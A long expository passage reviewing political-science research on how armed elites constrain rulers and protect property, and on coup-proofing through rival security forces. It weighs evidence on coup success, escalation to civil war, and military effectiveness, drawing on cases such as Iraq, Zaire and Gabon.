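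Such a council restrains him only if its members could rebel successfully. Let b be what an ally receives from the ruler, r the punishment for joining a rebellion that fails, and q the fraction of allies who must join for it to succeed. Each ally has his own rough idea of what a challenger would pay and does not know what the others have heard. When those private estimates are close to the truth, the model implies that an ally rebels if he thinks the challenger's offer is worth more than

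q(b + r).

If b and r are both 1 and half the allies must join, an ally whom the ruler pays in full rebels for an offer above 1. An ally whom the ruler has cheated receives nothing, so he rebels for anything above 0.5. If the ruler builds up his own forces until nine-tenths of the allies must join, even a cheated ally rebels only for an offer above 0.9, which is almost the 1 that a fully paid ally required before.

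Boix and Svolik give less weight than Myerson to courtiers' shared expectations. They doubt that expectations alone would decide whether people join something as dangerous as a rebellion, and they think the distribution of power matters more. They test this using the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as rough indicators of shifts in power between dictators and their allies. Both affected the existence of legislatures in the predicted direction. They also find support for the prediction that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. But neither indicator measures who commands troops, and a dictator who stays in power for a long time can still confiscate a great deal of property.

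In *Accessing the State*, Meng is more sceptical of councils on their own, arguing that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state. A high government post brings money, power and prestige, and over time its holder can become a serious challenger. A seat in an assembly that controls nothing gives its holder no way to punish a ruler who takes his land.

### A peace among armed elites

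The economists Douglass North and John Wallis and the political scientist Barry Weingast apply similar reasoning to whole societies in their 2009 book *Violence and Social Orders*. In what they call a limited access order, powerful people who could each use violence agree to respect one another's land, monopolies and offices. They keep everyone else out, which makes these privileges more valuable. Fighting would put the income from them at risk, so each has a reason to stay peaceful and to believe that the others will.

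Suppose two lords each receive 40 a year from their privileges. A war would destroy a quarter of their combined 80 and leave the remaining 60 to the winner. If they are evenly matched, each expects 30 from fighting and prefers peace. If one of them builds up his army until he has a 70 per cent chance of winning, he expects 42 and has a reason to attack. The weaker lord can prevent an attack by giving him some of his own privileges, but he then loses property even without a war.

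Monopolies that raise prices for ordinary buyers can help prevent a war that would also hurt those buyers. But a lord's title to his land still depends on his being strong enough to defend it. North, Wallis and Weingast do not think dispersed force is enough to give everyone secure rights. Their conditions for opening privileges to all include the rule of law among elites, organisations that outlive their members, and consolidated political control of the military. A balance of private armies may protect the elite's property while delaying protection for everyone else's.

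### Force that owners hold and force that the ruler divides

Both sides of this dispute can cite countries with several armed forces, but those forces may have opposite effects. A baron who raises and pays his own men can use them to defend his land against the king. A guard commander whom the king appoints, pays and can dismiss will defend that land only if the king orders it. So d rises when owners hold the force, but falls when the ruler divides a force he still controls, because an army that wants to punish him must first get past the guard. Moving 10,000 men from the army to the guard can lower d without changing the total number of soldiers.

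Commanders' ability to confer matters as much as the number of troops they have. Suppose ten families each own property worth 3 to the ruler, and seizing it from one family costs him 1 in lost revenue. If only the victim resists, the probability d that he loses power, which is worth 100 to him, might be 0.01. His expected loss is then 0.01 × 100 + 1 = 2, so he takes the property, and he can do the same to the other nine families one at a time. If all ten resist an attack on any one of them and d rises to 0.5, his expected loss is 51 and he leaves every family alone. A ruler who keeps his commanders apart therefore makes all their property less secure, even if he never reduces their troops.

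In practice, counterweights often fall between these two arrangements, particularly when a prince or clan leader commands them. He may have his own estates and may have led the same men for decades. The best test of whether the force is his or the ruler's is whether the soldiers would still follow him if the ruler dismissed him. If they would, and he could feed and pay them for a while, the force is at least partly his, and his relatives and business partners share in the protection. If they would accept a new commander right away, the force belongs to the ruler.

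Rifaat al-Asad's brigades in Damascus were loyal enough to follow him into a confrontation with his brother, the president. Their loyalty did not save him, because the other guards obeyed the president. A clan's own force restrains a ruler only if he has no force nearby that can defeat it, or if other commanders would side with the clan. For decades the Saudi National Guard seemed to belong to one branch of the royal family, yet in 2017 the government dismissed the prince who commanded it and detained him with other princes and businessmen.

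A force can also change from one kind into the other. *Accessing the state* describes appointees who use their positions to build their own bases of support, and a guard commander is well placed to do this. Rotating commanders prevents this, but it also gives them less reason to think long term. Property owners may do better under a commander who has held his post long enough to become a danger to the ruler, if they are his clients.

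### Landholders and slave soldiers

In general, medieval rulers in Western Europe depended on armed landholders, while those in the Islamic world brought in soldiers from elsewhere. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compiled data on the length of monarchs' reigns in both regions before 1500 as a measure of political stability. Reigns were similarly short in the two regions until some time in the tenth century. After that, European rulers lasted longer, partly because rivals overthrew fewer of them.

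Blaydes and Chaney attribute the difference to how rulers raised armies. The kingdoms that followed the western Roman Empire collected too little tax to pay for large forces, and Charlemagne required landholders to contribute troops instead of money. Horses and armour were expensive, so kings needed wealthy men, who arrived with their own equipment, archers and infantry. Because these men could also fight the king, he had to bargain with them. Muslim rulers relied more on mamluks, slaves imported from non-Muslim lands and trained as soldiers. Local notables had less bargaining power there because the ruler could fight without them.

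Kings surrounded by armed landholders stayed in power longer than sultans whose soldiers had no local ties. Myerson's argument may explain the difference, since supporters who can hold a ruler to his promises have less reason to look for another. Slave soldiers freed a sultan from depending on landholders, but they could depose him themselves. A sultan who expected a short reign and had little to fear from the notables had two reasons to take their property.

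In Egypt the mamluks governed the country themselves from 1250 to 1517. In a separate paper on their land system, Blaydes describes how they collectively controlled most of the arable land and made temporary, revocable grants of it to individual mamluks and other servants of the state. Armed men can evidently control most of a country's wealth together without any of them having a secure right to his share.

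*Feudalism as a contested concept*, a post on the blog Broadstreet, praises Blaydes and Chaney's work and explains why historians have largely ignored it. Many historians reject the word "feudalism". Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that it had too many definitions, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the supposed legal bond between lords and the vassals who held land from them. The post's author still finds the term useful, but expects historians to dispute some of the dates. Reliance on levies began long before Charlemagne, and mounted shock combat, in which armoured horsemen charge with lances, belongs to the late eleventh or early twelfth century. The date of shock combat is the more serious problem for Blaydes and Chaney's argument, because reigns had begun to diverge by then. Heavy cavalry can't have started the divergence, though it may have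 strengthened the landholders later.

The comparison is also only indirect evidence about the security of property. A long reign does not prove that a king left his subjects' land alone, and the two regions differed in other ways that affect how long monarchs last, such as their rules of succession. The comparison also does not test one armed force against several, since a sultan with a single corps of slave soldiers was not counterbalancing. It is better evidence that a ruler can be safer when he depends on armed property owners than it is for or against counterbalancing.

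### People outside the court

Armed supporters who restrain a ruler may protect only their own interests. Myerson notes that a leader can cheat people whom his courtiers regard as aliens without damaging his reputation at court. In his account of the island's revenue, two peasants often arrive at the same ripe field, and a fight would hurt them both. Each will accept whoever the ruler names as the owner, because he expects the other to accept it too. A secure ruler can charge the winner up to the full value of the harvest for naming him. If he charges the full value, the peasants gain nothing from their property rights, even though the captains' incomes can be safe.

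Protection sometimes spreads beyond the original supporters. Myerson traces the development of English common law around 1160 to Henry II's need to assure equal treatment to men who had fought on opposite sides of a civil war. Later rulers extended these rights to more of the population. Supporters may also see a breach of a formal constitution as a warning that the ruler will cheat them next. Their threat to depose him then protects everyone the constitution covers.

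People who share power may prefer to keep their numbers small. Myerson compares a ruler who pays each captain the minimum with an oligarchy whose members share the revenue equally. In his example, the ruler has 30 captains, who receive 2.5 each, while the oligarchy has 18 members, who receive 5 each. The oligarchs admit fewer people because each new member must get a full share. If challenges are rare enough, they have little reason to admit anyone. Equality among those who hold power can therefore reduce the number of people whose property is safe.

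*The Dynamics of Property Rights in Modern Autocracies* (Cao and Lagunoff, 2020) models an autocrat who acts for an elite in-group. In each period he decides how much to take from public assets and from the private assets of an out-group, but he has to preserve an appearance of consent. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The economics of autocratic legalism* (2023), Lagunoff explained that such an autocrat would like to make one enormous redistribution to his supporters and then protect property permanently. Without an independent judiciary, he cannot commit to stopping. He takes property indirectly, by nationalising it and then transferring it to his supporters through legal procedures.

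The model predicts that private wealth will become more concentrated and the public share of wealth will shrink, which is consistent with recent data from Russia and China. In the published version, *The Dynamics of Property Rights in Modern Autocracies* (2023), simulations fitted to the two countries' data show the gap between elites and the populace widening until mid-century. The gap is smaller in anocracies, which combine democratic and autocratic features. Lagunoff also expects lower growth, because assets end up with the wrong owners.

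Cao and Lagunoff treat the in-group as having a single set of interests, so their model cannot show whether rivalry among armed members would slow the transfers or speed them up. It does suggest how insiders can lose their protection when the ruler changes. A new autocrat first nationalises the previous elite's property, which can be popular with the public, who may not expect him to hand it on to his own supporters.

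## Whether rival forces prevent coups

A new ruler often takes the fortunes that his predecessor protected, so owners with ties to the current ruler have a stake in whether rival forces keep him in office. These forces could deter officers from attempting a coup or help defeat an attempt. The evidence that they help defeat coups is much stronger than the evidence that they deter them.

### How researchers measure counterbalancing

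Comparing many countries requires a numerical measure of how armed force is divided. The political scientists Aaron Belkin and Evan Schofer built one from *The Military Balance*, a yearbook on the world's armed forces, by combining the number of regular and paramilitary organisations in each country with the number of people serving in them. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, objects that this measure does not distinguish between two strategies, creating several small forces and creating one large one. He adds that their figures cover only 1966 to 1986, and that three-quarters of them are interpolated between years with real data.

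Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt extended the period to 1970–1999. They left out forces that could not fight a coup, such as port authorities and maritime police, and calculated an effective number for the rest. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the forces' shares of all personnel, the effective number is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + ...).

A single army scores 1 and two equal forces score 2. The score is about 1.22 whether the army is nine times the size of the guard or the guard is nine times the size of the army, although plotters in the army would be much less likely to succeed in the second case. Powell's own measure, the share of armed personnel who serve in paramilitary forces, distinguishes those two cases but not one large paramilitary force from several small ones.

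| Personnel | Effective number | Paramilitary share |
|---|---|---|
| Army 100 | 1 | 0% |
| Army 90, guard 10 | 1.22 | 10% |
| Army 50, guard 50 | 2 | 50% |
| Army 50, guard 25, militia 25 | 2.67 | 50% |
| Army 10, guard 90 | 1.22 | 90% |

Headcounts also don't measure how well a force fights. Powell contrasts Togo, where 750 gendarmes faced an army more than ten times as large, with Kenya, where the paramilitary General Services Unit was a quarter of the army's size. By some accounts, the Kenyan unit could have crushed the army on its own. The yearbook's early editions left out militaries with fewer than 5,000 soldiers, and its coverage of Africa was patchy until 1980.

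*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. The dataset goes beyond headcounts to record each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment. De Bruin compiled it from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. The details on command and deployment make it easier to identify forces that could resist a coup, but nobody can tell from them whether a force would resist, because its response can be observed only once a coup begins.

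Measures limited to ground forces also leave out navies, which usually have their own chain of command. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago, in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, found that between 1970 and 2007 countries with larger navies relative to their armies were more likely to experience coup attempts. They suggest that sailors have closer ties to the urban middle class because of where navies recruit and build their bases. The Ottoman sultan Abdul Hamid II kept his fleet in dock partly because he feared it would fire on the palace. Böhmelt and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is a correlation, but it is a reminder that a separate force helps a ruler only if its members would side with him.

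### Fewer attempts succeed

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Powell's dissertation reaches the same result with different data, yearly figures for 151 countries between 1962 and 2008, and indicates the size of the effect. His model first estimates whether soldiers attempt a coup and then whether the attempt succeeds, because countries with coup attempts may differ from the rest.

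None of his three measures of counterbalancing had a statistically significant effect on coup attempts, but all three reduced the chance that an attempt would succeed. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in paramilitary strength made success 31 per cent less likely. The same move on Belkin and Schofer's measure reduced the chance of success from 69 to 36 per cent. With more ground-combat forces, it fell from 77 to 22 per cent. The size of the effect depends heavily on how he counts the forces.

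Counterweights can greatly reduce a ruler's risk of losing power even if they deter no coup attempts. Suppose that soldiers attempt a coup in four years out of every hundred. If 69 per cent of attempts succeed without counterweights and 36 per cent succeed with them, counterweights cut the ruler's annual risk of losing power to a coup from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent. Attempts would have to increase by more than 90 per cent before the counterweights left him worse off. On the more modest estimate that counterweights reduce the success rate by 31 per cent, a 45 per cent increase would be enough.

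It is still odd that officers do not attempt fewer coups when a rival force lowers their chance of success. They may resent the new force. Another possible reason is that a ruler with a guard may cut the army's pay until soldiers are as tempted to rebel as before. Powell found fewer attempts where governments spent more on each soldier. The yearly chance of an attempt was 3.3 per cent at the 20th percentile of spending and 1.9 per cent at the 80th. Spending more on soldiers may therefore deter coups, while counterweights defeat those that occur, in which case a cautious ruler has to pay for both.

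Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in Zaire in 1965, paid for both rival forces and higher spending per soldier. In 1966 his army forced him to dismiss a prime minister it disliked, and he began to fear a coup. He created a series of guards, paramilitary units and new brigades, and by 1980 Zaire ranked in the 90th percentile on two measures of counterbalancing. Military spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. The analyst Steven Metz wrote in 1996 that Mobutu's rival forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell thinks that Metz overstates the number of coups and that Mobutu's system deterred plotters. Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years, but he took so many precautions against coups that nobody can tell from his case which one protected him.

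### Why the attempts fail

A second force might defeat a coup by making it hard to organise. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, and a meeting would arouse suspicion, so plotters may have to act first and hope that the others join. A second force might also defeat a coup by fighting it. Its members have reason to fight because plotters cannot credibly promise to keep them on. A new government would want to disband them for fear that the ousted ruler might use them to return.

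De Bruin compared these explanations in sixteen coup attempts, including attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. Twelve failed and four succeeded. According to *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of her 2020 book, resistance and the threat of it mattered much more than problems of coordination. That supports the idea that guards fight when they expect to lose their privileges along with the ruler. De Bruin also checked whether military strength could explain her results and found it only weakly related to counterbalancing and to the success of coups.

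De Bruin's sixteen cases are a poor sample for judging whether coordination problems prevent coups, because all of them are attempts that took place. If a colonel abandons his plot because he cannot safely approach the commander of the guard, there is no attempt to study. Her statistics partly address this objection. If counterweights stopped many plots at this stage, they should reduce the number of attempts, and she finds no such reduction. But a counterweight could discourage some officers and provoke about as many others, which would leave the total about the same. Her cases are better evidence that resistance defeats coups than that coordination problems rarely prevent them.

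### Whether counterweights deter plotters

Powell is often cited for the opposing view. His article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, published in the same year as his dissertation, covers 1961 to 2000 and concludes that both counterbalancing and military spending deter coups. *Coup-proofing: latent concept and measurement* (Jin 2024) reports a more mixed result from the same article. Paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success, while the number of ground-combat forces had no significant relationship with either. But in the dissertation, paramilitary strength did not significantly reduce attempts, and the number of ground-combat forces was associated with the largest fall in success. The claim that counterweights deter coups is fragile if one researcher's results vary this much with the measure and the years covered.

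In *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, Böhmelt and Pilster (2015) found that, in data for 1975 to 1999, the risk of a coup attempt fell as a country moved from a single force towards two equally strong ones, then rose. If they are right, a study that looks for a steady increase or decrease could miss the effect because the fall and the rise cancel out. An effective number of forces above 2 requires at least three forces, so adding a third large force may undo some of the protection that the second provided. But they found this pattern only for attempts and not for outcomes, which is almost the reverse of De Bruin's result.

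Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines coups in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013. Coups became less frequent, but an incumbent's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed constant. Both can be true if rulers stay in office longer. For example, a ruler who faces a 10 per cent risk each year for three years has a 27 per cent chance of losing power to a coup, while one who faces a 2 per cent risk each year for fifteen years has a 26 per cent chance. Albrecht thinks that coup-proofing ends cascades of coups and gives a ruler more time, but does not remove the underlying danger.

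He also finds that plotters tend to strike either soon after power has changed hands or when a ruler has stayed so long that he looks like a lame duck. Olson argues that a ruler with a long future has a reason to leave businesses intact. A counterweight may therefore give owners many quiet years in the middle of a reign but leave them exposed near the end, when the ruler has less to gain from future taxes. Albrecht adds that coups succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them, so counting forces alone could miss an important part of the danger.

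Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup d'État?*, tested which of 66 proposed causes of coups keep roughly the same effect whichever others a model includes, as a cause that matters should. They ran more than three million combinations on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, writes that this research left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers her findings consistent with his own, but would like to see whether her result on coup success holds with older measures.

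The finding that slow growth matters also conflicts with Powell, who finds that the economy has little influence on coups once he accounts for military spending and organisation. Both findings could be partly right, since a government in a growing economy has more money for its soldiers. Holding military spending constant would then hide some of the economy's effect.

### Which rulers create counterweights

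Different measures and periods explain some of the conflict between these studies, but a harder problem is that rulers don't create guards at random. Their reasons for creating them may also affect the risk of a coup. Suppose that 100 countries each have a 20 per cent yearly risk of a coup, another 100 each have a 4 per cent risk, and a guard reduces either risk by a quarter. The apparent effect of guards then depends on which rulers have them. If only the rulers of the high-risk countries do, the yearly risk is 15 per cent in countries with guards and 4 per cent in those without, so guards appear to make coups more likely.

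| Rulers with guards | Coups a year with guards | Coups a year without guards |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in high-risk countries, 20 in low-risk | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| 20 in high-risk countries, 80 in low-risk | 5.4% | 16.8% |

A simple comparison makes guards look harmful if frightened rulers create most of them, but makes them seem to prevent two-thirds of coups if secure rulers do. Researchers try to correct for this by including other causes of coups in their models, but they cannot observe everything a ruler knows about his officers. They also disagree about the direction of the error. Jin notes that in some studies rulers take precautions as the danger of a coup rises, while in others they do so as it falls, perhaps because a secure ruler risks less by provoking his army.

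Researchers also disagree about what counts as coup-proofing. Jin combines several indicators into a single score for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005, much as one might estimate a student's ability from answers to different exam questions. The indicators include security forces outside the army, purges, civilian ministers and cuts in military spending. Jin includes cuts because a poorer army is less able to carry out a coup, whereas Powell treats generous spending as coup-proofing because a contented army is less willing to attempt one. The same increase in military spending therefore counts as more coup-proofing under Powell's approach and less under Jin's.

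### The year after a new force appears

De Bruin finds that the odds of a coup attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight. The risk seems to depend on the type of force. New popular militias and intelligence services increase it, but she finds no statistically significant relationship for presidential guards or militarised police. Creating either of these may still raise the risk, since a real effect can go undetected when there are few cases.

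Her case studies compare four rulers who built new forces. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and survived. Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana created a presidential guard, Modibo Keita in Mali built up a popular militia, and both lost power to coups. The Malian case fits her statistics better than the Ghanaian one. During Stevens's seventeen years in power, his Internal Security Unit received Cuban advisers and modern weapons, and he eventually disarmed the regular army. Soldiers who expect to be disarmed may prefer to stage a coup first.

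De Bruin interprets the extra attempts as the army's reaction to the new force, but acknowledges that her data cannot rule out another explanation. A ruler who senses a plot may create a guard, and the plotters may then attempt a coup they would have attempted anyway. A ruler should wait if creating a guard would provoke a coup, but should create one at once if a coup is already coming.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, which appeared online in November 2025, examines how a failed coup affects a dictator's ability to divide his forces despite the risk of retaliation. The failure could well make this easier, because it exposes his enemies in the army and gives him an excuse to remove them. De Bruin points out that President Erdoğan purged Turkey's military and public service after the 2016 coup attempt. An army that has just lost a confrontation and many of its officers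 may be unable to resist the creation of a rival force.

This timing also makes De Bruin's finding harder to interpret. Countries that have recently had a coup attempt are more likely to have another, so if rulers often create counterweights just after a failed coup, some of the attempts in the following year may belong to the same crisis. But if the army is too weak to retaliate at such moments, an average over all new forces understates the danger to a ruler who creates one when his army is intact.

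### When the guards are the plotters

In Niger in July 2023, the presidential guard under General Abdourahamane Tchiani detained President Mohamed Bazoum, whom it was supposed to protect. The army command then accepted the takeover, saying that it wanted to avoid fighting between the forces. A month later in Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema, commander of the Republican Guard, removed President Ali Bongo. Studies of coups count such takeovers along with those by the regular army, so these cases do not overturn the finding that counterweights make coups less likely to succeed on average. But the average can hide the danger that a force meant to protect a ruler will seize power itself.

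Gabon's government had survived an earlier coup attempt in 2019, led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, himself a Republican Guard officer. Jin reports that forces under the interior ministry, including the gendarmerie, were crucial in stopping him. The same system of rival forces therefore stopped a coup led by a lieutenant but not the later one led by a general. That fits Singh's point that senior officers are more convincing when they claim to have won. A guard also starts with an advantage over the army, because it surrounds the president and its opponents would have to attack the palace with him inside.

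A regular army can still stop a coup by a presidential guard. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the presidential guard overthrew the government of President Michel Kafando, and protests broke out. Four days later, the leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore him, and the coup failed. Böhmelt and colleagues cite the view that the protests revealed how little of the country the guard controlled. A ruler who has made his army too weak to threaten the guard may have no other force that can stop a coup by the guard.

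In Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, the head of the president's own military office announced that the army had seized power. In Benin the following month, soldiers declared on state television that they had removed the president, but loyal troops defeated them with the help of Nigerian air strikes. Because rulers can receive outside help, a failed coup does not always prove that their own counterweights were strong enough.

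### From coup attempt to civil war

Resistance that can defeat a coup can also turn it into a civil war. A coup may be over in hours if all the soldiers in the capital belong to one army. But if a separate guard has its own weapons, commanders and reasons to fight, the plotters can win over the army and still face an organised enemy. A ruler needs to station rival forces close to the centre of power to stop a coup, yet *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin 2016) argues that escalation is most likely where several independent forces are close to that centre.

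De Bruin estimates that about 25 per cent of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. Most coup attempts still end without a war. Böhmelt and colleagues count 475 attempts between 1950 and 2016. If there had been 100 civil wars in those years, the 25 that began this way would have followed only about 5 per cent of the attempts. Less severe violence is much more common. De Bruin (2019) reports in *Will there be blood* that just under half of all attempts involve deaths.

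In her book, she finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate. She illustrates this with the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless but one in 1965 became a civil war. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of a counterweight, because a country can change in other ways between two coups. But the case studies agree with the statistical result, and both are consistent with her finding that counterweights work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist.

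Rival forces may also encourage wars that do not begin with a coup. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, studied 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 and defined a civil conflict as fighting between the government and an opponent in which at least 25 people die in a year. The predicted chance of a new conflict starting in a given year rose with the effective number of ground forces.

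| Effective number of forces | Yearly chance of a new civil conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

These figures do not measure how often coups turn into wars. A bloody coup can by itself cause the 25 deaths that count as a conflict, so Powell controls for coup attempts in the same year, which multiply the odds of a conflict by about 5.6. Rival forces are still associated with conflict even with this control. He attributes this mainly to the weakness of regular armies that have to fight rebels while the better forces guard the ruler. Here too, the association may partly reflect which rulers create counterweights, because a government that fears its officers may also have made enemies elsewhere.

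In a later study of authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011, Powell (2017) found that heavy coup-proofing considerably increased the likelihood of civil war where the risk of a coup was high, but found no change where the risk was low. A secure ruler can send his best troops against rebels, while one who fears a coup may keep them in the capital. Property owners in the provinces would then be least protected under the rulers who had coup-proofed most heavily.

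## What rival forces cost in war

Property owners in the provinces rely on the regular army to keep out invaders and rebels, and coup-proofing tends to weaken that army. Rival forces are only part of the reason, since promoting loyal officers over able ones and restricting training can ruin an army even where no rival force exists.

### How an army loses strength

Powell (2014) points out in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular army and makes it harder for units to coordinate. Suppose a government spends 100 on its forces, and each separate force needs 10 for headquarters, depots and schools. A single army would have 90 left for combat. Three forces would have 70 between them, and if the ruler kept 25 near the palace, only 45 would reach the front. In McMahon and Slantchev's formula, an equally competent enemy with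 90 would have an even chance against the single army but would beat the three forces two times in three.

The army loses more if the guards get the best men, as in Iraq, or the best equipment. When Syria received advanced T-72 tanks, it gave them first to the units closest to the Asad regime.

Rival forces also find it harder to coordinate. A modern attack needs infantry, tanks and artillery to act together and change plans quickly, but if the tanks belong to the guard and the artillery to the army, their chains of command may meet only in the ruler's office. A colonel who needs artillery fire must then wait while his request goes up one chain and down the other. If the ruler has also banned joint exercises, the two forces will have had no practice working together.

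The way the ruler treats his officers also does damage. Sudduth (2016) explains in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* that officers promoted for loyalty have little reason to learn to lead. Those he rotates often never get to know their troops. Officers also have reason to hide failures from him. The army may exaggerate threats to get a bigger budget, so he may dismiss a warning that is true. He may also misread accurate reports. According to IDA (2015), a US defence research institute, both Saddam and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, saw casualties among their own forces as partly a sign of military effectiveness, a view that may lead a ruler to mistake a failed attack for a successful one.

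Dividing the command duplicates costs, creates favoured guards and slows cooperation between forces, but it does not cause officers to be promoted for loyalty, rotated frequently or afraid to report bad news. A ban on joint exercises is harder to attribute to divided command, since a ruler can also impose one on the brigades of a single army. Rival intelligence agencies may even improve the ruler's information, because one can report what another is hiding.

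In *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2011) puts more weight on how rulers manage promotions, training, command and the flow of information in their armies than on how much they interfere. Hitler and Israel's David Ben-Gurion both kept tight personal control of their officers, and their armies fought well. South Vietnam's leaders generally chose officers for loyalty and restricted training, but they treated the army's 1st Division better. It fought about as well as North Vietnamese units, while most of the South's army did not. Comparing the division with the rest of the army holds the country, the war and the enemy constant, but the leaders may have favoured the division because it was better or more trustworthy to begin with.

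### Results in wars between states

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, measured the number of attackers killed for each defender killed in battles between states. If 300 attackers and 200 defenders are killed, the ratio is 1.5. They found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the higher this ratio was.

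They measured coup-proofing by the effective number of ground forces, so their result is specifically about divided forces. But they explain it by poor leadership and lack of initiative as well as poor coordination, and the first two depend heavily on promotion and training. If rulers with several forces also tend to promote cronies, some of the apparent effect of dividing the forces comes from the cronies. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi presents the same problem. Its army fought badly in Chad, but Gaddafi had not only built a large parallel security apparatus but also rotated officers, promoted them by ethnic and religious affiliation, and restricted joint training.

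Talmadge doubts that casualties are a good measure of how well an army fights. An army can lose few men because it is skilled, as the Americans were in 1991, or because it collapses, as South Korea's did in 1950. It can lose many because it repeats failed tactics or because it fights well to the end. Comparing both sides' losses helps, but an army that surrenders early can still have a respectable ratio.

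*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, by Narang and Talmadge, found that regimes that engaged in coup-proofing were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after allowing for regime type and material strength. Narang and Talmadge answered thirteen questions about each military, which Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* describes. They include whether an intelligence agency watches the army and whether the country has ever had a military coup. The answers cover much more than counterbalancing, so the study cannot isolate its effect. Victory is also an imperfect measure of fighting ability. For example, the Soviet Union won against Finland in 1939–40 despite fighting badly.

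Rulers who counterbalance may fight different kinds of wars from other rulers, which could distort both comparisons. Leaders who fear a coup sometimes start a foreign conflict to divert their officers. Powell argues that counterbalancing makes this less attractive, because the ruler has less to fear from his officers and a weaker army to send abroad. If he is right, enemies may start a larger share of these rulers' wars, probably when they expect to win.

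### How Iraq learned to fight Iran

In 1980, Iraq had serious internal security problems but few serious external threats. Bharadvaj and Woods write in War on the Rocks that Iraq organised its military to prevent a coup and then could not win the war it started. Many of the loyal Baathist officers who led the invasion of Iran that September were incompetent. Their slow advance gave Iran time to recover from its revolution and push them back.

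Both sides then spent most of six years in a bloody stalemate. Iran had three times Iraq's population and a larger economy, while Iraq had stronger allies and more and better weapons. Talmadge argues that neither could use its advantages because both mismanaged their armies. In the early battles, Iranian regulars trained by Americans in the 1970s showed more tactical skill than the revolutionary volunteers, but Iran's leaders never properly combined the two forces.

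Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, draws on Talmadge's research to describe how Saddam changed the way he ran his army in 1986, when Iranian troops were about 100 kilometres from Baghdad. He had replaced some failed commanders early in the war, but he had still severely limited training, centralised decisions, split up his commanders' authority, restricted contact between units and directed intelligence agents at his own forces. In 1986 he reversed nearly all of these practices, enlarged the Republican Guard and sent it into battle. Most Guard units received advanced training and avoided the frequent rotation of officers that had hurt the regular army. They coordinated more easily and fought well. Saddam still kept a guard force in Baghdad to protect against a coup.

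*The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats around him. The timing supports this explanation, since Iraq's advantage in weapons had not broken the stalemate in the earlier years. But Iraq also raised conscription from about 30,000 men a year until 1985 to roughly 70,000 a year after that (Modern War Institute, *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War*), and it used chemical weapons. Better management was probably one of several causes.

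Iraq fought better without putting its forces under one command. Saddam enlarged the Republican Guard, his counterweight to the regular army, trained it properly and used it at the front. That suggests much of the earlier weakness came from restrictions he could lift while keeping his forces divided. Division may still have weakened Iraq, because a single army without those restrictions might have done better.

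Nuri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014, faced a similar choice and kept his best troops near the capital. He took direct control of the Iraqi Special Operations Forces and expanded them from about 4,500 men to 10,000. In 2010 he purged dozens of experienced intelligence officers in favour of inexperienced loyalists. When about 800 Islamic State fighters advanced in June 2014, as many as two army divisions, up to 30,000 soldiers, fled. That August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite forces around Baghdad. Powell thinks the two leaders chose differently because Saddam expected to lose power if he lost the war, while Maliki feared his rivals in the capital more than the rebels.

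### Allies and unconventional weapons

In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that a ruler who has weakened his army and faces a foreign enemy will try to compensate by forming alliances or pursuing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam feared that a larger conventional army would endanger him at home, so he had his forces use chemical weapons against Iran.

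Tests by Brown and colleagues on worldwide data for 1970 to 2001 support both predictions. Governments hide weapons programmes, so the data probably miss some. The researchers expect these gaps to make a real link harder to find, not to create a false one. The result for alliances also holds when they count only allies stronger than the country.

The direction of cause is less certain for alliances. A ruler who divides his army may look for an ally to make up for the weakness, but the political scientist Hillel Frisch argued that having a powerful patron, especially the United States, lets a regime divide its forces more. Both could happen in the same country, if a ruler who divided his army and then found an ally felt safe enough to divide it again.

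These substitutes may explain why some coup-proofed regimes survive among stronger neighbours, but they are less useful against rebels. A nuclear weapon may deter an invasion, but it cannot guard a warehouse or clear a road. An ally may defend the ruler and the capital but leave distant towns undefended.

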